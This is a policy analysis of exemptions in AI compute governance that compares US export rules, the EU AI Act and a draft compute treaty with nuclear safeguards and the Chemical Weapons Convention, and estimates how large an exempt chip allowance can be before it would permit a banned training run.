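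The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, narrows that exclusion and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from an embargoed country or Macau. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips are sold, its owner or operator must get a license. Existing providers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions."

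Access counts as significant when it exceeds 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Using Perkins Coie's conversion, that is about 760 high-end GPUs, less than half of the old annual allowance for small orders. If they are H100s, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 38 days and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a little over a year. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct the training of a leading model at one site, but it would not enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

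The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one facility. This is a sensible way to handle distributed training, but it may leave a gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 GPUs from each of ten unconnected providers and apparently stay below the threshold at all ten. Without fast links between the groups, its 7,000 GPUs would work well for inference and many separate experiments, but less well for a single large training run. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, and Morrison Foerster suggests they address how it adds up computing power across sites.

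The rule also overrides an older exemption in US export law, which normally excludes foreign-made products that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the license requirement by putting an American chip into a foreign server.

The new rule has two exceptions that work quite differently. The first is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see next. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat." Because this exception covers a workload, it has the weakness described earlier, that somebody has to know what the chips are running. A GPU that ranks videos in the afternoon may be able to train a language model at night. The data center and its suppliers have to make inquiries about their customers, but the rule's summary lists no reporting requirement for this exception. If they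 have no further duties, BIS will not automatically learn how many chips operate under it.

The other exception depends on nationality. The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that someone reports the transactions. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report, not the exempt company. This helps the regulator because a few large sellers can report on many buyers and have less reason than the buyer to understate an order. But a seller may not know which chips the buyer has since moved, scrapped or rented out.

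The monthly reports may already have begun, since *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, puts the first deadline at December 1. Gayed regards the exception as an advantage for American companies over foreign competitors in fast-growing cloud markets. He has a point, because if a Malaysian company and an American one built identical data centers on the same road, only the Malaysian one would need a license. BIS's argument is about the risk of diversion, and American courts can at least reach an American parent company more easily. A rival government would probably find the commercial explanation more convincing. A treaty that exempted companies by nationality would invite the same suspicion.

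The exemption for American companies covers only part of the rule. If an American data center in Malaysia rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, the separate license requirement for remote access would still apply.

The legal position of older arrangements is less certain. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centers that served Chinese companies "contestable." When people don't have to register an excluded activity, they have no official decision to point to if the government later decides that the law covered it. Recording an exemption protects its holder and also informs the regulator.

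### Which exemptions can officials count?

The table separates the provisions by criterion and by whether anyone has to tell the authorities about them.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What it leaves out | Criterion | Who must notify the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | Workload | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, in force | Pure scientific research; development before release | Workload | Nobody, unless a model bound for the market will pass 10²⁵ FLOP |
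| EU AI Act, in force | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP that the Commission accepts as posing no systemic risk | Case by case | The provider, which must argue its case |
| California's SB 53, in force | Models up to 10²⁶ operations; most duties for developers with revenue up to $500 million | Size, actor | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Models up to 10²⁶ operations; academic research at universities | Size, actor, workload | Nobody |
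| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Models and clusters below the reporting thresholds | Size | Nobody |
| AI Diffusion Rule, repealed November 2026 | Orders up to 26.9 million TPP a year | Size | The exporter, with a copy of the buyer's certificate |
| AI Diffusion Rule, repealed November 2026 | Shipments to validated end users | Actor, site | The user, by application and two chip counts a year |
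| November 2026 export rule, in force | Remote access up to 12 million TPP | Size | Nobody, for access below the threshold |
| November 2026 export rule, in force | Commercial recommender systems | Workload | The rule's summary attaches no report |
| November 2026 export rule, in force | American companies in the five listed countries | Actor | The exporter or other party transferring the chips |

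If an exemption doesn't require anyone to notify the authorities, they cannot calculate how much computing it covers. If half of all AI chips in Europe did exclusively military work, the Commission would get no figure for them under the AI Act, and any calculation of the exempt share of Europe's computing would leave them out.

Even a certificate with little detail gives officials some useful information. If 200 foreign buyers had used the small-order exception in one year, BIS could have calculated that they received at most 340,000 high-end GPUs in total, provided their certificates were honest. It could also have checked whether any of the buyers shared an address or owner. Such a high maximum would have given BIS a reason to lower the limit or ask for actual quantities.

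The chip counts for validated end users would have been much better, because they gave quantities for each facility and BIS could audit them. But they would have shown only where the chips were on two dates a year. In the six months between counts, 5,000 H100s could complete three consecutive runs of 10²⁵ FLOP without being moved.

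## How have nuclear and chemical weapons treaties handled exempt activities?

Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have included exemptions for decades because the materials they control also have permitted uses. Uranium can be used in submarine reactors as well as in bombs, and scientists who test gas masks need real nerve agent. Drafters had to decide how much a state could withhold from inspection and what it still had to report. Some of the resulting rules would suit AI chips much better than others.

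### Uranium for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Their agreements with the agency follow a 1972 IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153.

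A submarine reactor is military but it isn't a weapon, so the NPT permits it. Navies don't want foreign inspectors aboard, however, and paragraph 14 of the template lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity." The IAEA text sets out these steps:

1. The state informs the agency of the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep this material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will turn the material into a weapon while it is outside safeguards.
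2. The state and the agency make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity." The agency could therefore object to how often a government reports, but not to its having submarines.

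The fuel is therefore exempt from inspection, but it must still be declared and must not be used in weapons. The earlier suggestion that a navy declare only its total compute would follow the same principle. Governments accepted that principle for nuclear fuel more than fifty years ago, but this is only weak evidence that a military might agree to declare a total, because no state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14.

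The paragraph also sets no maximum quantity and no end date, so a country that fuels a submarine reactor for the vessel's whole life could keep that uranium out of safeguards for about thirty years. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, calls the provision a loophole in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*. He expects the submarine programs of Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade, beyond the agency's accounting. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a metric ton would be enough for forty.

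### Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. It formally asked to begin negotiating its paragraph 14 arrangement in March 2023 (IAEA, 2024). The fuel will be weapons-grade uranium, enriched to roughly 93% to 97%. However, the reactors will arrive as complete welded units that never need refueling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

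Talks were continuing in June 2026. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) reports discussions about the new facilities and the "material balance area," the zone in which the IAEA compares what has entered and left with what remains. Inspectors have already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. Australia maintains that the IAEA will be able to confirm, at every stage of the submarines' lives, that nobody has diverted declared material or misused a declared facility, and that nothing is undeclared. This promise is ambitious because the fuel will spend months at sea inside a sealed reactor.

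Australia and the IAEA still had no arrangement by September 10, when a British diplomat addressed the agency's Board of Governors for all three AUKUS partners. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) rejects China's objections to the program as politically motivated. The partners say that the NPT permits transfers of nuclear material at any enrichment level for non-weapons purposes, and that states may negotiate safeguards with the agency in confidence. Once Australia and the agency's staff agree on a text, it will go to the Board "for appropriate action."

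That phrase leaves open what the Board could do if most of its members disliked the text. Paragraph 14 requires "the Agency's agreement" but doesn't specify whether the staff or the member governments give it. A treaty on compute would need to be clearer. The confidentiality also has a drawback. Rauf complains that after four years, other states still had little specific information about the reactors, the fuel or how inspectors would account for them.

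Brazil is negotiating under Article 13 of a separate agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspectorate. Article 13 corresponds to paragraph 14, though it refers to "special procedures." Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions (IAEA, 2024) and submitted its first proposal in May 2022 (Brazil, 2022). At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Brazil described regular consultations since then on how to protect sensitive technology while letting the IAEA confirm that nobody has diverted material. Rauf had heard that these talks had made more initial progress than Australia's.

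The Brazilian and Australian cases carry different risks. Brazil's fuel will be enriched to less than 20%, which makes it unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment, but Brazil can enrich uranium itself. Australia will have bomb-grade fuel but no enrichment plant. Brazil also has more time to settle the terms because its first submarine is 13 years behind schedule, according to Petrov (2026) in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*.

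The countries seeking these exemptions have an interest in each other's success. Australia supports Brazil's right to confidential talks and opposes "parallel processes" that might expose those talks to political pressure (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*). It takes the same position on its own talks.

South Korea has since joined them, unveiling a submarine project in May 2026 with fuel below 20% enrichment and a first launch planned for the mid-2030s. The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that the agency's head welcomed Seoul's commitment to work closely with inspectors. The inspectors have some reason to be careful, because the IAEA found in 2004 that South Korea had carried out enrichment and plutonium experiments over many years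 without reporting them.

Rauf fears that each program sets a precedent for the next. Three states have sought the same treatment within about five years, which is consistent with that concern, but precedent can't be the whole explanation because Brazil's submarine plans are much older than AUKUS.

Slow negotiations would be a bigger problem for AI. Brazil's talks have lasted nearly five years. If computing needs fall to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after five years an exempt cluster could do work that would have needed about 240 times as many chips when negotiations began. The limit on exempt chips would have to fall while the talks were still going on.

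### Small quantities

The same template has two simpler exemptions, in paragraphs 36 and 37. The state has to request each one, so the agency at least learns that it is in use.

Paragraph 36 picks out particular uses and materials. It exempts gram quantities of fissionable material in the sensors of instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope useful as a heat source. Paragraph 37 exempts small stocks of anything else, up to these totals for the whole country:

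- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with the uranium weighted by enrichment;
- 10 metric tons of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment;
- 20 metric tons of depleted uranium at or below 0.5%;
- 20 metric tons of thorium.

The Board can raise these amounts, but only for every state alike. (States with very little nuclear material can also sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most routine inspections.)

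The one-kilogram limit applies to a weighted total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium at 20% enrichment or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a kilogram at 93% counts as 0.93 kilograms. Below 20%, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. A kilogram at 5% counts as 5 × 0.05², or 0.0125 kilograms, so a state could exempt 80 kilograms of it. The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20%, so a state gains nothing by staying just below that threshold.

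H100-equivalents weight chips in a similar way, but only by their individual computing power. Fast links between chips make large training runs possible, so negotiators could copy the nuclear approach and count a chip in a tightly linked cluster more heavily than a standalone chip.

If a state wants to process or store exempt nuclear material together with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to the exempt material again. Compute-monitoring regimes could copy this rule, so that an exempt group of chips would lose its exemption as soon as its owner connected it to a monitored group.

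The one-kilogram limit works mainly because it is far below what a bomb needs. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, so a state's whole allowance is an eighth of that. Unlike the plutonium limit, a limit on exempt chips protects against a forbidden training run only for a certain time, because chip-hours accumulate while the amount of plutonium stays fixed. An eighth of the illustrative 10²⁵ FLOP run would be about 875,000 chip-hours, which 1,200 H100s can supply in a month. In eight months, the same chips could complete the whole run.

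### Facilities that the United States leaves out

The five recognized nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards at all. Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to this in 1967, during the NPT negotiations, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They worried partly that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American facilities to inspection too, except those with direct national security significance. The United States signed the resulting agreement in 1977, and it took effect in December 1980.

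The United States lists the facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and can add or remove entries as it sees fit. The IAEA has chosen to inspect only a few of them, since it gains little by checking whether a country with thousands of warheads has diverted civilian fuel to make another. The list excludes facilities with direct national security significance, and the United States does not have to justify leaving a facility out or declare how much material the facility holds.

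The United States' nuclear safeguards agreement lets it decide which activities to exclude from inspection because of their "direct national security significance." This exclusion does little harm because the NPT already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, and it offered to accept inspections for the sake of fairness. Using the same wording in a compute treaty that limited everyone's training runs would be riskier, because a secret American or Chinese data center could then break the treaty's main rule.

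### A metric ton of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed limits. It bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. But armies need small amounts of these chemicals to test masks, detectors and antidotes, and a few have medical or research uses.

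The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in quantities that those purposes justify. A country may never hold more than one metric ton in total, or acquire more than one metric ton in any year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or removing them from old weapons. The limit on holdings prevents gradual stockpiling, and the annual limit stops a country from repeatedly using up and replacing its full allowance within a year. The small-order exception in the American AI Diffusion Rule had only an annual limit.

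The convention then restricts where production may take place:

| Facility | Permitted purposes | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | All four | The national one-ton limits; reaction vessels of at most 100 liters each, and 500 liters in total for those above 5 liters | Declaration, inspections and on-site instruments |
| One other facility per country | Protective | 10 kg a year | Declaration, inspections and on-site instruments |
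| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Declaration, inspections and on-site instruments |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | None under these rules |

The limits on equipment are especially useful because a plant with small vessels cannot produce hundreds of tons even if its owner decides to cheat. Inspectors can also measure a vessel without learning what the chemists are working on. A compute-monitoring regime could apply the same principle by capping the number of chips at an exempt site or the speed of the links between them.

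Usefully, oversight also increases with the danger. Laboratories making a few grams don't have to declare anything, while the main production site, which may serve military purposes, has inspectors and permanent instruments.

One metric ton is too little to support a chemical war but far more than a terrorist attack requires. The full allowances of all 193 members of the convention combined would come to less than half of one percent of the chemical weapons Russia declared when it joined, which was about 40,000 metric tons. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few liters of impure sarin. The limit offers no protection against that kind of attack, so the convention has to rely on guards, locks and national criminal law. AI resembles the terrorism case if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster.

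### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It may dispute the perimeter of the site, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

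The site could be an aircraft factory or an intelligence headquarters with secrets unrelated to chemicals, so the host may use managed access. Its permitted measures include:

- removing sensitive papers and covering displays, stores and equipment;
- shrouding computers, logging them off and switching off devices that display data;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or the products of their breakdown;
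- having the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors enter certain areas.

The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that any object it has covered or room it has closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a breach.

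The restriction on samples is the best idea on the list. With an instrument that shows only whether sarin is present, inspectors can reassure a suspicious neighbor without revealing the factory's other chemistry. No equivalent device exists yet for AI chips. The rest of the list is less encouraging, because chemical inspectors can do their job after the host has covered its computers and logged them off, while compute inspectors would have to inspect those computers.

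As far as the public record shows, no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The organization has rehearsed them, but managed access has never been tested in a real challenge inspection of a host with something to hide. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states tend not to use such powers when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no evidence from such inspections that managed access works under pressure.

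### Why chips are harder to check than uranium

Nuclear accounting methods carry over well to compute. Inspectors add up the material that enters and leaves an area, measure what remains, and report how much is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. Compute accounting does the same with chip-hours. Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium powder, which sticks to pipes, because they are separate items and can carry serial numbers.

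A count of chips reveals much less about how they were used. When uranium comes back from an exempt activity, inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment to find out whether any is missing. They can also wipe the surfaces of a building and find particles that reveal past enrichment. A chip used to train a forbidden model comes back intact and looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and the model may be on a drive in another building. Paragraph 14's rule that safeguards apply again when material returns would still work for chips, but the inspectorate would learn almost nothing about what they did during the exemption. For that, it would need records that the site had made while the chips were running.

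Checking what leaves a site also helps less with AI than with missiles, because a model can leave through a cable. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This method suits an exempt site because the inspectors can stay outside, and at a data center it could show whether anyone was adding or removing chips.

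Switching a chip to a new job takes minutes, but a 10²⁵ FLOP run would still occupy 5,000 H100s for 58 days, so an inspector who could check without warning on a few random days would have a fair chance of catching it. The risk is greater if the host gets notice or the exempt site is very large. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about 70 hours. Under the timetable for a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host could start the run when the inspectors landed, finish it, move the model elsewhere and switch the chips to harmless work before it had to let anyone in.

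### Three inspections or seven

Even a small difference over how many inspections to allow can prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect some suspicious sites in the other's territory. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

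The Soviet offer of three inspections and the American request for seven were, as Daley puts it, political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than results from seismology. The Soviet side also saw each extra visit as another opportunity for espionage. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already indicated that two to four would be enough, so the request for seven looked like bad faith. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but the gap between three and seven was the easiest obstacle to understand, and politicians in both capitals could use it to measure concessions.

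The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It exempted underground tests, the only kind for which verifying a ban required intrusive inspections. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out more than a thousand further tests there. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

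A treaty could leave out military computing in the same way. Inspections are most intrusive there, and if negotiators cannot agree on how much of it to exempt, the simplest way to save the treaty is to exempt all of it. A state that wanted to do forbidden work could then do it under the military exemption.

An exemption invites this kind of bargaining because it is usually set by a single number. Suppose one government wants 7,000 exempt H100s and its rival will accept only 3,000. The larger cluster could complete the 10²⁵ FLOP run in about six weeks and the smaller one in about 14. If the treaty has to prevent such a run for a year, both limits are too high, and the governments would be arguing over a difference that doesn't affect whether the rule works.

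## How large can the exempt share be before the rule fails?

An exemption is too large if its holder could finish a forbidden training run on the exempt chips before anyone found out. Four quantities determine whether that is possible:

training compute = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic. The illustrative calculations below also use 50%, so they give slightly shorter times than the earlier calculations, which used 40%. At 50%, an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10²² in a year.

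The compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips multiplied by how long they run, so someone with half as many chips can finish the same run in twice the time. Negotiators therefore have to decide which training run the rule must prevent and estimate how long a violation might go unnoticed before they can calculate how many chips to exempt.

### Sixteen chips

The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how the formula works. Besides setting thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bars anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each of these three limits and to match the largest training runs of late 2025.

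| Size of run | Significance | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this size | 14.5 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of older models above this size | 145 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training above this size | 4 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Roughly the largest runs of late 2025 | 1,980 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate times half as long as those in the table because they assume the chips work with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for the table. Since the draft counts 8-bit operations in full, a cautious negotiator should use the shorter times.

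The 16-chip limit protects the ban on large new models much better than it protects the limit on retraining existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but tries to prevent major modifications. Sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed the 10²³ FLOP retraining limit in about five months, or in half that time using 8-bit numbers.

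MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are so low because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, so any limit carries risk. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing. The draft agreement would therefore ban training that many companies can already afford.

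An online commenter thought a limit of 16 chips was too low, because a cluster of that size would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest current training runs, which had not caused a catastrophe. A limit of about 64 H100s would be enough to keep small clusters 50 years away from that level, even if training methods became ten times more efficient.

One of the draft's authors replied that the two sides were mostly measuring against different thresholds. The commenter had asked how long a small cluster would need to catch up with the leading models, while the draft aims to keep it below 10²⁴ FLOP. The author's arithmetic is right. Sixty-four H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year, or six months with 8-bit numbers, so the higher limit would make a banned run practical. That leaves open whether 10²⁴ is the right ceiling, and the commenter has a point that models trained with far more compute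 have been in use for some time.

A lower limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, although a two-year training run would be unprecedented and someone might notice it. Scher and colleagues nevertheless say the limit may have to fall to eight H100s.

### One percent

A percentage cap would be easier to negotiate because it applies to every country equally and a small percentage sounds harmless. But if the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, 1% of them is 100,000 chips, which together could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days, or one of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

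The world now has considerably more chips than that. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, projected growth from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. On that path, the stock in December 2026 would be about 40 million. This is only a forecast, but it is good enough to show the scale of the problem. One percent of that stock would be 400,000 chips, which could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 29 days and the 10²⁴ run in less than an hour and a half.

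A fixed percentage therefore allows more exempt computing every year without anyone renegotiating it. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about existing chips that a regime might fail to locate, arguing that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion."

Solving the formula for the exempt share gives the largest exemption that would still prevent a given run for a year. One year is an arbitrary choice, and a regime that expected to discover violations within six months could allow exemptions twice as large.

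| Run to prevent | Approximate maximum number of exempt H100s | Share of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 63 | 0.0002% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,300 | 0.02% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 31,600 | 0.08% |

Even a rule against only the largest runs of 2025 would thus fail at an exempt share of about a tenth of one percent if one government held all the exempt chips. Rival governments are unlikely to lend each other their secret clusters, so each could reasonably have its own allowance of this size. The allowance would have to be the same number of chips for each government, because a percentage of national computing would give the largest exemption to the country with the most chips.

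Governments may ask for larger exemptions than these maximums. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses that Chinese government surveillance, industrial systems and uses close to the military take about 45,000 H100-equivalents. This is the least certain number in the analysis, because military AI leaves almost no public trace. If it is roughly right and all of those chips were exempt, they could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ run in eight and a half months, or a 10²⁴ run in about 12 hours.

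A government could reduce its need for exemptions by keeping more of its computing outside sensitive military facilities. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in such facilities because this would make verification much harder. Physical restraints, such as slow links between small groups of exempt chips, could also make a larger allowance safe by reducing the utilization a big training run could achieve.

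### When a percentage makes sense

Percentages are more defensible if the main fear is that a rival will get ahead. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which whoever has the most computing power tends to keep the most capable AI if everyone has access to the same improvements in training methods. A regime aimed only at the most capable systems at any given time could therefore concentrate on the largest users.

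Suppose a country's exempt cluster has 1% of the world's chips and its rival's largest open project has 10%. If training efficiency triples each year, the exempt cluster is about two years behind. The rival might accept that risk, especially if it could respond within two years.

This reasoning doesn't work for a treaty that limits how large a model anyone may train. The open project has to stop at the limit, however many chips it has, while the smaller exempt cluster can secretly continue and could produce the most capable model in the world. A percentage cap is therefore least suitable for treaties with the strictest limits on training.

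### Pooling small sites

Scher and Thiergart would exclude computers that could not support a large training run, including most CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) and most GPUs not meant for data centers. They also hope for chips that run finished models well but are very inefficient at training. Current inference chips are not limited enough, because a capable state could do the missing operations on other chips. New designs would take at least two years to develop and test.

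Exempting a site because it has only a few ordinary AI chips is riskier. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a state might divide among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Google had already trained some of its Gemini models across multiple data centers by 2024. Google had fast connections and no reason to hide, but researchers have also found ways for distant sites to exchange updates less often. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could easily afford the difference.

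The same problem affects the 16-chip limit. Four clusters of that size working together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or in about 15 months if pooling added 30% to the work. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a state would need about 2,600 clusters, at a cost of around $1.3 billion in 2025 prices. The money wouldn't deter a major power, but the project would be much harder to hide than four rooms with 16 chips each, because it would need so many buildings and people that someone would probably talk.

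The draft by Scher and colleagues does prohibit this. It counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, partly to prevent illicit distributed training. And it bans research into training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities.

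However, an inspector who found one of the four rooms would see a legal number of chips and would have to find the other three to prove a violation. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales, but its article on small clusters sets no national total. A total like the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-ton limit would help, but governments would have to know roughly how many small clusters they had, so exempting them would save less work.

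### Better training methods

The same chips can also train more capable models as methods improve. Computing needs fall to a third each year, according to a 2024 estimate. MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster decline, but gives no figure. If the 2024 estimate is right, the number of exempt chips would have to fall from the 31,600 in the table to about 10,500 after one year and 3,500 after two to maintain the same protection.

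Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A timetable for reducing an allowance could handle steady improvement, but a jump of this size would suddenly make an exempt cluster too large. If the invention came from the exempt cluster, other countries might not know about it. Scher and Thiergart also warn that AI could take over much of the research into training methods and make progress faster.

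Steady progress also gives a patient violator a reason to wait. If efficiency triples every year, each month of waiting shortens a planned run by about 9%. A run that would take longer than about 11 months therefore finishes sooner if its owner waits for better methods before starting. The owner of 16 H100s, who faces a 1,980-year run, would finish soonest by waiting seven years and then training for 11 months. After about eight years in total, the owner would have a model as capable as the largest ones of late 2025.

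This extrapolation is very rough, because nobody knows whether the trend would last that long, and 16 chips might not have enough memory for such a model. But it suggests that the choice between 16 and 64 chips matters much less than whether research into training methods continues. On the same assumptions, an owner with 64 chips would need a little over six and a half years, only 15 months less than an owner with 16. The commenter's assumption of a tenfold improvement over 50 years would be reasonable if the draft's research ban worked well, but at the current rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

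An exempt site could undermine that ban too. Researchers test new training methods with many small experiments, which need far less computing than a full training run. If inspectors are not allowed to see what the site's chips are doing, its owner could develop better methods there and use them elsewhere.

These calculations all assume the danger comes from training a new model. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips, and Scher and Thiergart note that a laptop can already run some small ones. If an exemption holder had a copy of a dangerous model, no useful allowance would be small enough to be safe. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before such a model exists, because afterward a treaty would also have to control inference. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Newer models may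 be capable enough, which would make any exemption for inference riskier than the formula suggests.

### Chips that nobody declared

A government that wants to cheat can add hidden chips to its exempt ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone account for nearly 300,000.

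These chips are hidden from the United States, but Beijing may know about them and could declare them under a treaty. Still, they show how many chips can escape a rule that a powerful government is trying to enforce. If the median is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, and a 1% exemption would have covered 20,000 of them, or one for every 33 smuggled chips.

Negotiators should therefore exempt no more than the number of unmonitored chips that would be safe, minus the number that might be hidden. If a country could safely hold 31,600 unmonitored chips, but its rivals could not rule out that it was hiding 30,000, they could safely exempt only 1,600. In Epoch AI's median estimate, 5% of the smuggled chips would be enough to use up the entire allowance.

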